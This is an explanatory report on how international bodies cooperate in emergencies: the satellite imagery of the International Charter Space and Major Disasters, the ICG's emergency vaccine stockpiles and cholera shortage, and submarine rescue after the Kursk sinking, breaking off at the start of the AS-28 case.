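The Charter's founding text covers natural phenomena and technological accidents that cause great distress and involve loss of life or large-scale damage. It mentions pollution by oil and by toxic or radioactive substances, so a reactor accident would qualify. In practice, most requests concern weather. According to the Charter's *Annual Report 2024*, floods accounted for 48 per cent of that year's activations and storms for 24 per cent. All six activations for man-made disasters were for oil spills.

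A disaster must also be sudden, which rules out droughts. The deadline for a request is ten days after the event, according to *International Charter Space and Major Disasters* by UN-SPIDER, the UN programme that helps countries use satellite data in disasters. Emilie Bronner, who represents CNES in the Charter's secretariat, says in *Earthquake in Turkey and Syria* (2023) that satellite images are often of little use in heatwaves and epidemics.

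The Charter does not cover armed conflict or refugee crises. The founding text never mentions war and even lets defence bodies submit requests. The exclusion appears in the 2016 membership guidelines and the annual report, so members could presumably change it without rewriting the founding agreement.

A user can request images before a disaster strikes, because the Charter counts the period immediately before a disaster as part of the crisis. In 2024 the Charter received such a request for a storm approaching the Dominican Republic, but the storm changed course and the request was no longer needed.

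Members may reject a request if they think other efforts would suit the disaster better. They seem to have had little reason to do so in 2024, when they received 89 requests and carried out 85 activations. Three requests were withdrawn, and staff merged two about the same storm. Trained users probably know the rules well enough not to request help with ineligible disasters such as droughts.

### Who can ask

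Only authorized users and a few partner organisations can activate the Charter directly. An authorized user is usually a national civil protection agency. At first, authorized users were mainly from the members' own countries, but since September 2012 any country's disaster authority has been able to apply under the Universal Access policy. An applicant must be able to download and use maps and to handle a request in English, according to *Charter Universal Access* (2019). It also signs a document on procedures and practises a simulated activation.

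By early 2025 there were 98 authorized users in 87 countries, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters*. Countries without one can get help through an intermediary.

| Route | Activations in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized user, for its own country | 41 | 48% |
| Authorized user, for another country | 2 | 2% |
| United Nations bodies | 26 | 31% |
| Asian Disaster Reduction Centre, for members of Sentinel Asia | 16 | 19% |

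Sentinel Asia is a regional network that uses satellite data in emergencies. Both requests made on behalf of another country came from New Zealand, for Samoa and Papua New Guinea. Such requests accounted for 18 of 45 activations in 2007, but they have nearly disappeared as more countries have gained direct access. The UN route remains important and also serves aid organisations. *International Charter space data to support Red Cross and Red Crescent* describes how the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation gained access in 2017 through UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre.

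Under the text, the affected country is expected to ask for help, but members may also act on their own initiative. The Assistance Convention does not let foreign teams do this, but satellites pass over a country whether or not it has asked for help.

### From a telephone call to a map

The *Charter Activation Process* sets out who does what after a disaster:

1. The authorized user calls a confidential number and submits a form with the place, time and type of disaster.
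2. An on-duty operator, available at any hour, checks the caller's identity and the form.
3. An emergency on-call officer chooses the satellites that can deliver the most suitable images soonest, drafts a plan and contacts the members.
4. The members program their satellites accordingly, if they can meet the request.
5. A project manager, appointed for that disaster, finds out what else the user needs and coordinates the work.
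6. Map makers, whom the Charter calls value-adding specialists, interpret the images and mark features such as flooded streets or damaged buildings.
7. The end user receives the maps through the project manager. This may be the authorized user or another organisation on whose behalf it called.

An activation usually closes within about 30 days, after which the project manager writes a report that includes the user's comments.

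The on-call officer can work from scenarios that members have prepared for each type of disaster. These set out how members will coordinate and which satellites are suitable. Radar works at night and through cloud, so it is valuable for floods. Optical images look like photographs and are better for showing damage to roads and individual buildings.

Users accept the Charter's terms when they register, and each agency keeps control of its own satellites, so an activation does not need the signed plan that a nuclear assistance mission requires.

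Nine agencies take weekly turns providing the on-call officer. The workload depends on luck, and in 2024 Argentina's agency handled 15 calls while ESA handled only four. Some officers rarely see a real emergency, so the Charter runs two refresher exercises a year for them.

All the agencies work on one online platform, which ESA built and operates. In 2024, no fault held up activations for more than two hours. A single platform makes it much easier to combine images from different countries, but a longer failure would affect every activation.

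The last steps require the most human labour. According to the blog post *25 years of the Disasters Charter* (2025), people still do most of the interpretation, though algorithms help to outline floods. In 2024, 36 organisations, including universities and national mapping agencies, supplied 85 project managers, 25 of whom came from UNOSAT.

### Türkiye and Syria, February 2023

A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye and Syria at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023. The Turkish disaster authority, AFAD, requested activation at 7:04, and the United Nations did the same for Syria at 11:29. As Bronner describes, eleven space agencies prepared their most suitable satellites from a pool that then held more than 60.

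Airbus (2023), whose high-resolution Pléiades Neo satellites were taking part in a Charter activation for the first time, reports that the Turkish authorities received the first pictures the following day. That was at least 17 hours after their request. Cloud over the region made imaging harder in the first hours and days, and radar could only partly make up for it because non-experts find radar images hard to interpret.

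Syria's request came almost four and a half hours after Türkiye's. The extra step through the United Nations may explain some of the delay, and so may the difficulty of getting information out of a country after years of civil war. The Charter's round-the-clock desk could not shorten this delay because it happened before anyone contacted the desk.

People trapped under rubble need help within hours, so a satellite image that arrives on the second day is late for them. Bronner emphasises other uses, such as finding passable roads and bridges for aid convoys. Images can also show where survivors have gathered in stadiums or other open spaces, so relief workers know where to send water and food.

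The European Union's Copernicus emergency mapping service and UNOSAT were also working on the disaster, according to UN-SPIDER. Several services may have given responders similar information, so it would be hard to credit any particular rescue to the Charter alone.

### How quickly usable maps arrive

The Charter's thousandth activation came on 3 November 2025, when UNOSAT requested images after an earthquake in northern Afghanistan. By then the Charter had responded to disasters in 146 countries and could call on more than 270 satellites, according to *1,000 activations for the International Charter*. That was more than four times the number Bronner described in 2023, probably in large part because commercial operators fly many small satellites at once.

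The Charter was activated a record 85 times in 2024, compared with 63 times in 2023 and an average of 38 times a year since 2000. The total rose from 941 activations at the end of 2024 to 1,000 ten months later. Those 59 activations are equivalent to about 70 in a full year, still far above the long-term average.

Published figures for speed differ widely because they measure different things. The Canadian Space Agency says the first image taken after the disaster arrived within two hours in 90 per cent of activations. That figure covers a year with 63 activations, which matches 2023. But *Voices from the Ground*, also from the Charter, puts the wait for the first crisis information at one to two days. Part of the gap is the time it takes to turn images into maps. Sandro Martinis, who does this work at the German space agency DLR, says it usually takes several hours and he may have more than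 1,000 images to choose from.

The two-hour figure is still surprising, because in the Turkish case the first pictures arrived the next day. Either that activation was among the slow 10 per cent, or the two hours start at some point after the request, such as when a satellite takes the picture. The one-to-two-day estimate is the more useful guide for a rescue team.

An image that arrives quickly may also be useless, for example because clouds cover the town. The Charter therefore measures two delivery times, one for the first image and one for the first image that map makers use. In 2024 members and companies provided 28,359 images, or about 334 per activation, though according to the annual report map makers do not use all of them. After floods in Brazil that April, map makers received about 1,600 images.

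### Whether responders use the maps

Authorized users must assess each case and report how they used the material, which gives the Charter regular evidence. Its published accounts are favourable. Rafael Pereira Machado of Brazil's disaster centre says his agency used the Charter after major flooding to plan expeditions and look for survivors. Georgiy Korolev of Russia's emergencies ministry says a helicopter can show the local picture, while a satellite image "provides the large scale". These accounts show that people in charge of relief look at the maps and value them. They are weaker evidence about results, because the Charter chose which accounts to publish and nobody knows what the officials would have done without the images.

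The images from the thousandth activation showed little damage. Images like these could still help a government avoid sending scarce rescue teams to a district that doesn't need them, although a satellite looking straight down can miss cracked walls or a collapsed lower floor.

It is easier to measure how many disasters the Charter responds to than how much its response helps. The Charter's annual report for 2024 lists the 18 disasters with the most deaths since 2009, and the Charter responded to all of them. It responded to 17 of the 50 deadliest natural disasters of 2024. Some of the other 33 may have been unsuitable for satellite imaging, the government may already have had good maps, or nobody may have thought to request the Charter's help.

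### Rival powers in one system

CNES's *International Charter "Space and Major Disasters"* calls the arrangement a "unique coalition transcending the usual political and economic divides". CNES is a founder and hardly neutral, but the 2024 record largely supports the claim. More than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian agency Roscosmos handled 13 of the year's 85 calls as on-call officer, and China's agency handled eight. While on call, Russian or Chinese officials decided which American and European satellites to ask for. Roscosmos also nominated four project managers and helped write the annual report with ESA, EUMETSAT (the European weather satellite organisation) and the French and German agencies.

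Russian satellites supplied about 490 new optical images that year. Chinese satellites, some of them owned by companies, supplied about 1,100 optical and radar images, not counting those from satellites that China shares with Brazil. Both were modest shares of the roughly 18,500 new images from all sources. But the number of images is a poor measure of a country's contribution, because some images cover a far larger area or show much more detail than others.

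Russia and the United States also received help through the Charter in 2024. Russia received it for two floods, a wildfire and an oil spill, and the United States for a hurricane in October.

The most visible friction between members was technical. Only 48 per cent of the images from Russia's Kanopus-V satellites passed smoothly through the shared system, compared with 98 per cent for the American GeoEye-1. The Russian images had trouble mainly because files lacked descriptive data or had blanks in their folder names. The system could not process images from the United Arab Emirates' KhalifaSat at all, so these failures do not match political divisions.

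Adding members to the Charter has proved harder than keeping it going. *The International Charter “Space and Major Disasters”* (2021), a set of slides UN-SPIDER published in December 2021, listed the accession of Belarus's national academy of sciences as in progress. Three years later Belarus still wasn't a member, although its satellite was on the Charter's list and had supplied 66 archive images. Politics is an obvious possible reason, since a single member can block an accession and Belarus had let Russia use its territory for the invasion of Ukraine. There may also be a technical reason, as the satellite had supplied no new images in 2024.

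When its board met in Tokyo in October 2026, the Charter had 17 member agencies, the same number as before the invasion. South Korea's new space agency joined the board at that meeting and will help set policy from 2027. The unchanged membership is encouraging, but it does not show how much work Roscosmos still does, and the detailed evidence of its participation dates from 2024.

### What the exclusion of war contributes

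If the Charter covered armed conflict, Ukraine could request pictures of a shelled city. Roscosmos would then have to help document damage done by Russian forces or openly refuse. American agencies would have to consider whether their images of a Russian border town could help Russian commanders. Ruling out such requests in advance saves members from arguing about each one.

The rule depends on the cause of the disaster, so a country at war can still get help with a flood. The Charter responded to floods in Sudan in August and September 2024, during the civil war there, and in Palestine that November. The rule is easy to apply when heavy rain causes the flood, but it would be harder to apply if a dam burst near a front line and each side blamed the other.

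The cooperation may have survived mainly for reasons other than the exclusion. The signatories are technical agencies that can work together without their governments signing anything new. Each agency decides which images to release, and a picture of a flooded town reveals little that a rival's satellites could not photograph. Every member also benefits, since no country's satellites are always in the right place. Some navies with tense relations have likewise agreed to help rescue each other's submarine crews.

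Whatever its benefits, the exclusion of conflicts leaves people in war zones without the Charter's help. A hospital director in a bombed city may need a map of open roads as urgently as one in a flooded city, but cannot get it from the Charter. The Charter's *Global Reach* notes that UNOSAT also maps damage from conflicts, so some of this help is available elsewhere.

### Liability for a wrong map

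A wrong or late map can cause harm. For example, a relief lorry could fall through a damaged bridge that the map marked as safe. Article 5.4 requires members to make sure that authorized users confirm they will not take legal action against members over injury, damage or financial loss. This promise covers failure to provide a service as well as mistakes in providing it, so an agency runs little risk of a claim from the user for missing a deadline.

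The clause is simpler than Article 10 of the Assistance Convention and protects the helpers less fully. The user gives up its own right to sue but does not promise to defend the agencies against other people's claims or to pay those claims. The lorry driver's family has signed nothing, so whether it could sue would depend on national law. The clause also protects only "the parties", meaning the signatory agencies and operators. Outside map makers and companies that supply images would need a contract, a licence or some other law to protect them.

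Weaker protection may be enough here, because the helpers don't travel to the disaster and responders can check a map against what they see on the ground. The clause also has no exception for deliberate misconduct, so as written, a user would give up a claim even if an agency had knowingly supplied a false image. The text has no procedure for resolving such a dispute.

### Licences and private satellites

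The Charter's images are free for users, but their owners control how they are used. Each member submits a data policy, and optionally a licence, when it applies to join. The shared platform provides the licence terms with the images, and users may use the information only for the purposes agreed with the Charter's secretariat. The finished maps usually go on a public website. A disaster authority can therefore show the public which areas are flooded, but it may need permission to use the original images later, for example to plan new housing.

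Private companies have become essential to the supply of images. In 2024 American commercial satellites provided 16,269 images, 57 per cent of the total, and contributed to 67 of the 85 activations. The outside contributors that year included Maxar, Planet and BlackSky from the United States and the Finnish radar company Iceye. The Charter allows satellite operators to join as full members, but these companies supply images under separate agreements and have no vote on the board.

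American commercial satellites provided the Charter with 18,293 images in 2018, 2,980 in 2020 and 15,800 in 2023. The number depends partly on which disasters happen and how large each image is, so the 2020 drop does not prove that companies withdrew help. Still, the Charter now relies heavily on firms that also sell their images to other customers.

Licences and prices also keep many people outside the Charter from getting high-resolution images when they need them. Sözcü's *Dünyayı uzaydan saniye saniye izleyecek* reports that a non-profit organisation called Common Space plans to launch its own relief satellite in July 2027, built and operated by the satellite company Satellogic. Common Space wants to serve disaster responders, journalists and human rights researchers, and hopes to have six satellites by 2030. Fundraising is still under way.

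## How a small committee allocates emergency vaccine stocks

A dose of vaccine, unlike a satellite image, can serve only one person, so someone has to choose between countries when several have outbreaks at once. The International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision (ICG) has done this since 1997. Its four members are the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's agency UNICEF, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). No government has a seat, whereas the IEA's Governing Board represents every member government.

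### The stockpiles

The four agencies founded the group after major meningitis outbreaks in Africa and later extended it to other diseases. The table uses figures from WHO, which also provides the group's secretariat.

| Vaccine | ICG role since | Emergency reserve (doses) | Released by October 2022 (doses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 1997 | 4 million (recommended for 2023) | Almost 64 million |
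| Yellow fever | 2001 | 6 million | About 99 million |
| Cholera | 2013 | 5 million | Almost 73 million |
| Ebola | 2021 | 500,000 | 7,370 |

A fifth stockpile, for mpox, was launched on 27 August 2026 and was due to start operating in September, according to allAfrica (2026). Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for lower-income countries, pays for it.

Manufacturers store the doses until the ICG decides where to send them. Governments therefore cannot keep the doses at home, as they can a radiation team, although the country where the factory is located could still restrict exports.

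### From request form to first injection

Any country with an outbreak can apply. The health ministry usually does so, but an ICG member agency working in the country can also apply on its behalf. Maffioli and Lu (2025), in *Allocation of Oral Cholera Vaccines in Africa*, describe what the cholera form asks for:

- cases and deaths for each place and week
- cholera outbreaks and vaccinations in the past three years
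- laboratory results, with 10 to 20 confirmed cases
- the number of people to vaccinate and the doses needed
- a vaccination plan and a map
- the country's capacity for patient care, clean water and cold storage

The members then weigh the state of the outbreak, the vaccination strategy, the doses left in the stockpile, any vaccine the country already has, and its ability to run a campaign. They review only complete applications. WHO sets out the timetable:

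| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the request | Government | Within 7 days of confirming the outbreak |
| Circulate it to the members | ICG secretariat | 1 day |
| Decide by consensus | The four agencies | 2 working days |
| Deliver the vaccine to the country | UNICEF | 7 days |
| Start vaccinating | Government, with help from the agencies | Within 10 days of arrival |

If everyone kept to these time limits, vaccination would begin about four weeks after the country confirmed the outbreak. But the first and last limits are only recommendations to governments, and the ICG's two days to decide start only once it has all the information it needs. The IEA's treaty deadlines have a similar weakness.

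Before the vaccine leaves, the country must also show that it has enough cold storage and give UNICEF the customs and regulatory approvals.

Gavi pays for the cholera, meningitis, yellow fever and Ebola stockpiles. Countries eligible for its support get the vaccine free and can get help with the cost of the campaign. Other countries must reimburse the cost of the vaccine and its transport, and find their own money for the campaign. *Global oral cholera vaccine use, 2013–2018* (Pezzoli, 2019) reports that in six cholera campaigns between 2013 and 2016, the vaccine cost $1.85 a dose and the average total cost was $2.98. Price does little to limit demand because the poorest countries pay nothing for the doses, so the committee has to ration them.

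### Which steps cause the delay

Pezzoli, who worked on WHO's cholera team, measured each stage of emergency cholera vaccination from 2013 to 2018. The median times were 26 days from the start of the emergency (for an outbreak, the first laboratory confirmation) to the request, 5 days to approve it, 13 days for the vaccine to arrive and 15 days until vaccination began. Another week for immunity to develop brings the total to 66 days.

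The committee's decision took 5 of the 59 days before vaccination began, including any time spent waiting for missing information. The stages that depend most on the government, before the request and after the vaccine arrives, took 41 days. These sums are approximate because the medians for separate stages do not add up exactly to the median for the whole process. Pezzoli's own discussion gives a median delay of three months before vaccination.

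*Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks* (Delport, Muellenmeister and colleagues, 2026) found longer delays in outbreaks between 2000 and 2023. Vaccination began on average 105 days after the start of a cholera or yellow fever outbreak and 75 days after the start of a meningitis outbreak. The paper counts from the start of the outbreak rather than its confirmation. A few very slow responses can also raise an average considerably, and some of the cholera outbreaks may predate the stockpile.

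Shipping is slow too. *Reform of the International Coordinating Group for Vaccine Provision* (2019), an article in WHO's weekly bulletin, reports that between 2016 and 2018 vaccines arrived within seven days for only 18 per cent of approved requests. It describes licensing and customs authorisation as a major cause of delay. The figure is hard to reconcile with Consultant360's *WHO has Improved Emergency Vaccine Response Time* (2018), which reports that ICG staff claimed in a presentation that vaccines were arriving within seven days of a request. The 18 per cent figure is more convincing, because it comes from WHO itself, reflects badly on the system and fits Pezzoli's median of 13 days.

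A government can avoid some of this delay by preparing before an outbreak. Nigeria held a cholera workshop at the end of May 2017 and licensed the vaccine six weeks later. An outbreak began in Borno state on 16 August, and Nigeria sent its request on 5 September. According to *The reactive vaccination campaign against cholera emergency in camps*, the ICG approved it immediately and 915,005 doses reached Abuja ten days later. Even then, Nigeria took twice as long to send the request as the vaccine took to arrive. The second round was slower because Nigeria was unsure whether enough vaccine was available and waited six weeks before applying again. The ICG took nine days to approve that request, and the doses arrived a month later.

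Local conditions, not just paperwork, can delay vaccination. During a 2019 meningitis outbreak in Burkina Faso, the first campaign began six days after cases crossed the epidemic threshold, because the country used its own stock. In two other areas, vaccination began only after 67 days, a delay that *Expansion of Neisseria meningitidis Serogroup C Clonal Complex 10217 during Meningitis Outbreak* attributes to insecurity and difficult geography.

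More recent figures also suggest that the main problem comes after detection. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* examined 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases in 12 countries. The countries detected 73 per cent of the outbreaks on time and notified the authorities on time in 78 per cent, but completed the early response within seven days in only 39 per cent. That response includes measures other than vaccination.

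Immunization Agenda 2030's *Outbreak detection and response* counts a cholera campaign as timely if it begins within 27 days of cases crossing the epidemic threshold. In 2021, one of ten cholera campaigns met this standard, as did eight of 29 campaigns across all the diseases it counted. Gavi's *Annex A* (2025) reports that 4 per cent of the outbreak responses Gavi supported in 2024 were on time, down from 2023. Demand also rose, from 35 outbreaks that needed vaccination in 2023 to 50 in 2024 (Gavi, 2025).

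These delays probably caused many deaths. Delport and colleagues simulated outbreaks in a population of 50,000 and compared the historical averages with a response that begins on day 15. The faster response prevented 80 per cent of cholera cases and 35 per cent of meningitis cases. For yellow fever, it prevented between 0 and 35 per cent of cases, depending on how many people were already protected and how suitable the area was for transmission. Fifteen days is ambitious, as it is shorter than the median wait for a cholera request alone.

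### The cholera shortage

Cholera cases began rising worldwide in 2021, and by 2022 countries wanted far more vaccine than the 35 million doses manufacturers could produce that year. In October 2022 the ICG cut the standard course in an outbreak from two doses to one. Preventive campaigns, which protect people in high-risk areas before an outbreak, also stopped.

The ICG chose to use one dose because a fixed supply then protects more people in the short term. Pezzoli cites an average effectiveness of 76 per cent for two doses, lasting at least three years, and 69 per cent for one dose within the first year. With 10 million doses, a two-dose campaign reaches 5 million people and protects about 3.8 million of them, while a one-dose campaign reaches 10 million and protects about 6.9 million. The one-dose campaign protects more people as long as one dose is more than 38 per cent effective, which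 is half the figure for two doses. The estimate for one dose is uncertain, but nearly all of its range, 35 to 85 per cent, is above that threshold. Protection from one dose wears off sooner, so the same district may need vaccine again.

Even with single doses, supply fell short of requests in 2024. Countries asked for 61 million doses, and the ICG approved a record 40 million, according to Lokmat Times. That was eight times the reserve of 5 million, so the stockpile depended on factories continually replacing what it released. The stockpile ran out in October, Maffioli and Lu report.

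Even before the shortage, approval did not guarantee delivery. Of the 55.4 million doses approved between 2013 and 2018 for emergencies and long-term cholera control, 19.3 million had still not been sent by the end of that period because supply was too low. Countries often had to divide approved requests into smaller shipments or postpone less urgent campaigns.

A simpler version of the vaccine helped manufacturers catch up, and annual supply reached nearly 70 million doses in 2025. In February 2026, WHO, UNICEF and Gavi announced that preventive campaigns would resume, beginning in Mozambique. allAfrica reports that a first allocation of 20 million doses was going to Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bangladesh. One dose was still standard in outbreaks, and two-dose campaigns were considered case by case, according to The Independent's *WHO announces restart of preventive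 cholera vaccinations after nearly 4-year halt*. Giving two doses to everyone covered by the 2024 requests would take about 122 million doses, far more than the 2025 supply.

Between October 2022 and the announcement, emergency doses reached nearly 139 million people, according to Mediafax's *OMS reia vaccinarea preventivă împotriva holerei după trei ani de pauză*. But only one company, EUBiologics of South Korea, was making the vaccine in the quantities needed for mass campaigns, so a problem there could bring the shortage back. Cholera deaths also continued to rise in 2025 despite the increase in vaccine supply, even though reported cases fell. WHO recorded 7,870 deaths that year, according to EconoTimes' *WHO Says 2030 Cholera Target Remains Achievable After 7,870 Deaths* (2026). People with cholera also need prompt treatment, and their communities need clean water.

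### Should four agencies decide?

The argument for a small committee is that it can decide quickly, and that agencies working in the field can judge whether a vaccination plan is realistic. No government has to vote on a rival's request or its own. From 2006 to 2018 the ICG handled 291 emergency requests and approved more than 125 million doses. Gavi's *Emergency vaccine response has cut infectious disease deaths* reports research estimating that emergency vaccination reduced deaths by nearly 60 per cent. This is good evidence for stockpiles, but it does not show that four agencies allocate the doses better than another body would.

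The countries whose people need the vaccine have no vote, which is the obvious objection to this arrangement. Member agencies can also help decide on requests they submitted themselves. Of 85 cholera vaccine requests from African countries between 2013 and 2019, WHO submitted 18 and MSF submitted 10, according to Maffioli and Lu's data. The need for consensus limits favouritism, but a country without an active partner agency may find it harder to prepare a good application.

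Maffioli and Lu also found that, after an outbreak, vaccine was less likely to reach countries in crisis than other countries. This may reflect trouble in preparing requests or receiving shipments rather than any bias in the ICG. The evidence is weaker that vaccine was more likely to reach countries with strong institutions, because the estimates for weak and strong institutions overlap so widely that the difference could be due to chance.

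As stockpiles and outbreaks multiplied, the ICG's partners asked for an independent evaluation of its strengths and weaknesses, according to WHO's *High level meeting for the Evaluation of the International Coordinating Group* (2017). The evaluation covered 2006 to 2017, and its scope included the transparency of decisions. By 2019 the ICG had a new oversight body and an Accountability Framework, which left the four agencies free to make their own decisions. The framework makes UNICEF, manufacturers and governments responsible for delivery, so the committee can meet its own targets while most vaccine arrives late. This division is fair to the committee, which cannot clear customs, but a country waiting for vaccine needs someone to be accountable for the whole process.

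Other critics object to the evidence the ICG demands. *Rapid cholera outbreak control following catastrophic landslides and floods*, a case study from Uganda, describes the application as a time-consuming exchange of messages. The committee decides quickly, but a ministry may spend much of the 26 days before its request gathering data for the form.

The ICG can release vaccine before cases are confirmed when the danger is clear. In October 2017 the stockpile provided 900,000 doses for Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh before anyone had reported cholera there. *Preventing cholera outbreaks through early targeted interventions* praises this decision but contrasts it with Yemen, where no vaccine arrived that year despite nearly a million suspected cases. It criticises WHO for failing to mount a campaign and for arguing that vaccination was inappropriate during an outbreak. Pezzoli records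 that the ICG approved an emergency request for Yemen in 2017, which the applicants later cancelled, so the committee was not the only obstacle.

The main reply to the critics is that requiring evidence keeps scarce doses from going where they would do little good. The ICG refused 13 cholera requests between 2013 and 2018, three of them because the outbreak was "too mature" for vaccination to make a difference. Delport and colleagues found that even a slow response was better than none, which is a reason to approve such requests when there is vaccine to spare. When supplies are short, a late campaign in one country may use doses that could stop a new outbreak in another.

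Maffioli and Lu propose that the ICG either approve response plans in advance or use automatic triggers based on early surveillance data. Either could shorten the longest delay, since a ministry would no longer have to assemble a full application during an outbreak. But triggers could not determine who should go without in a year like 2024, when countries requested 50% more vaccine than the ICG approved.

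## How navies rescue each other's submarine crews

Rescuers usually have only about 72 hours to reach the crew of a sunken submarine (NATO, 2008). *Submarine Rescue Standards* (Leavitt, c. 2012) counts more than 40 countries that operated submarines, of which 15 had any rescue capability. Most crews would therefore depend on a foreign navy, and in August 2000 no standing arrangement existed to bring one quickly.

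### The loss of the Kursk

The Russian nuclear submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea after a practice torpedo exploded and set off several others. It came to rest about 108 metres down, well within reach of rescue vehicles. Of the 118 people aboard, 23 survived the explosions and gathered in the ninth compartment, at the stern.

| Date in August 2000 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12th, about 11:30 | Explosions sink the Kursk |
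| 12th, 22:30 | Russia's Northern Fleet declares an emergency |
| 13th, evening | A Russian rescue craft reaches the wreck and collides with it |
| 14th | Russia announces the accident; Britain offers its rescue service |
| 15th | Britain approves moving its rescue team to Norway |
| 16th | Russia accepts the British offer |
| 19th, evening | The British rescue vehicle LR5 arrives on a Norwegian ship |
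| 21st | Norwegian and British divers open the hatch and find the submarine flooded |

The dates of the offer and its acceptance come from a minister's written answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. Some accounts date the acceptance to 17 August and attribute it to President Putin.

The LR5 arrived a week after the sinking. Britain took two days to offer it, Russia took two more to accept, and getting it to the wreck took another three. The journey would have taken longer if Britain had waited for an answer. The Independent's *No sign of life on stricken sub* reported that Britain flew the LR5 to an airport near Trondheim before Russia had agreed to anything.

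The Kursk lay in international waters, according to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kursk Accident* (2001). Foreign ships could sail there, but a sunken warship still belongs to its own state, so they needed Russia's agreement to dock with the submarine. Russia also kept overall command of the rescue, according to a second ministerial answer in Hansard (2000).

Disagreements continued after help arrived. Russia's deputy prime minister, Ilya Klebanov, said the Kursk's hatch could not be opened, while the Norwegians, whose divers had inspected it, thought it could. Rear Admiral Einar Skorgen, who coordinated the Norwegian and British teams, complained of wasted time. He had to go to the Russian fleet commander several times to keep the work moving, according to The Irish Times' *Intact hatch on Kursk can be opened*.

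The divers opened the outer hatch at 7:45 on 21 August. By noon they had concluded that the whole submarine was flooded, and the three countries decided together not to dock the LR5 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The Kursk Accident*).

### Whether earlier help could have saved anyone

Russian officials disagreed about how long the 23 men lived. Prosecutor General Vladimir Ustinov said the submarine had flooded completely within eight hours. He also said the men's notes showed the effects of carbon monoxide within 90 minutes, according to The Moscow Times' *Ustinov Inspects Hell Inside Kursk*. One officer's note suggests they did not live long after 3:15 that afternoon, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. If either estimate is right, the men died before the fleet declared an emergency, and no foreign navy could have saved them.

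In March 2002, however, Vice Admiral Vladislav Ilyin, a senior naval staff officer, thought that life in the ninth compartment had ended "on the third day", according to AccessWDUN's *Russian admiral says 23 Kursk sailors could have remained alive after disaster* (2002). That would be 14 August.

The LR5 reached the wreck four days after Britain approved its move and three days after Russia accepted. If Ilyin was right and Russia had asked for help on the evening of the accident, the LR5 would have arrived at that pace on 15 or 16 August, probably still too late. Russia's own craft had a better chance because one tried to dock on the morning of the 14th, but it could not form a seal over the hatch.

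The evidence from the notes favours the prosecutors, and Ilyin offered his view as a personal opinion. So Russia's delay probably caused no deaths. But nobody outside the submarine knew that at the time, and the same delay could have killed a crew with more air.

### A liaison office with no power to command

In 2003 NATO and an international working group on submarine escape and rescue created the International Submarine Escape and Rescue Liaison Office (ISMERLO). It opened in Norfolk, Virginia, in 2004 and has been at Northwood, near London, since 2013, according to TurDef's *NATO observed submarine rescue operation at TCG Alemdar*.

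The office owns no rescue vehicles. Its main tool is a password-protected website with a register of submarines, rescue equipment, national contacts, airports and seaports. The register also lists "vessels of opportunity", ordinary ships with enough deck space and strength to carry a rescue system. In *ISMERLO*, a briefing from the office, Samuels counts 41 participating countries.

When a submarine is missing or in distress, an alert giving its position goes up on the website. A calculator estimates how soon each rescue system could get there. Countries use a shared overview page, forums and private messages to arrange what to send, and the office's experts advise the submarine's navy on the scene or remotely. The aim is to minimise the "time to first rescue", meaning the time until the first survivor is out. The nearest vehicle may not be the fastest choice if no suitable ship is in port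 to carry it.

In *New International Submarine Rescue Coordination Center Opens* (2004), William Orr, the office's first coordinator, describes it as a link between the country with the disabled submarine and those that can help. He stressed that it was "not the group that's directing everything". The office cannot act for a government that does not want help. Similarly, the IAEA's assistance network had no part in the Fukushima response because Japan never asked for its help.

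The register depends on navies supplying good information. Members are supposed to update their entries, prepare a national plan and train the people who would use the website. According to Leavitt, China had more than 60 submarines around 2012 but had supplied no details of its rescue arrangements. He considers the office's response very fast when it received an alert about the American submarine San Juan in 2007. That alert was false, so it tested how quickly navies could mobilise but not whether they could rescue anyone.

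### A hatch that other navies can use

A rescue vehicle docks by settling on the rescue seat, a flat ring around the submarine's escape hatch. Its operators pump the water out of the space between the two craft, and sea pressure then clamps the vehicle to the hull. Once the seal holds, the crew can open both hatches and climb across.

The force on the seat is large:

force = depth × weight of a cubic metre of seawater × area inside the seal

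A seal enclosing a circle 1.5 metres across would have an area of about 1.77 square metres. At the depth of the Kursk, 108 metres, the water would press on that area with a force of about 196 tonnes (108 × 1.025 × 1.77). At 610 metres, the limit of NATO's rescue vehicle, the force would be about 1,100 tonnes. The seat must therefore be strong as well as the right size. Nothing on the hull may get in the way of the vehicle.

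Navies have to fit a submarine's rescue seat before an accident, because it is part of the vessel's structure and nobody can add one on the seabed. NATO therefore wrote a common standard, STANAG 1297, which countries outside the alliance can also use. JFD, a company that surveys rescue seats, gives the current standard as ANEP/MNEP 85 in *Submarine rescue response planning*.

Under the procedure Leavitt describes, an independent authority certifies each seat from inspection records, and a team reporting to the international working group approves that authority. The submarine's navy must check the seat's condition every three years. JFD also prepares a technical data package for navies that operate rescue vehicles, so they can study a foreign submarine's hatch before they need to use it.

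During the Kursk rescue, governments had to work out in the middle of the emergency whether foreign rescue equipment would fit the submarine. On 15 August, a Pentagon spokesman warned that American equipment might not (Csongos, 2000). Three days later, RFE/RL (2000) quoted the commander of the British rescue team as saying that the LR5 submersible would fit, but he was relying on an assurance from Russia.

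Rescue craft can fail to dock even when a submarine has a matching hatch. Russian craft repeatedly failed to dock with the Kursk, a Russian submarine, amid storms, strong currents and flat batteries. A wreck may also lie at a steep angle, though the NATO vehicle can dock with a hatch up to 60 degrees out of alignment, according to Luke's *Underwater Rescue*.

Standard parts also save time on land. The American rescue system travels in pieces that match ordinary 20-foot shipping containers, so many kinds of aircraft and lorries can carry them. Workers can start welding fittings to the ship before the last piece arrives. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets safety rules for ships, certifies in advance which vessels are suitable.

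### AS-28, August 2005

Five years after the Kursk sank, seven people were trapped aboard AS-28, a small Russian rescue submarine of the same class as the craft that had failed to dock with the Kursk in 2000. AS-28 became entangled in cables from an underwater listening array off Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific coast, and sank to about 190 metres.

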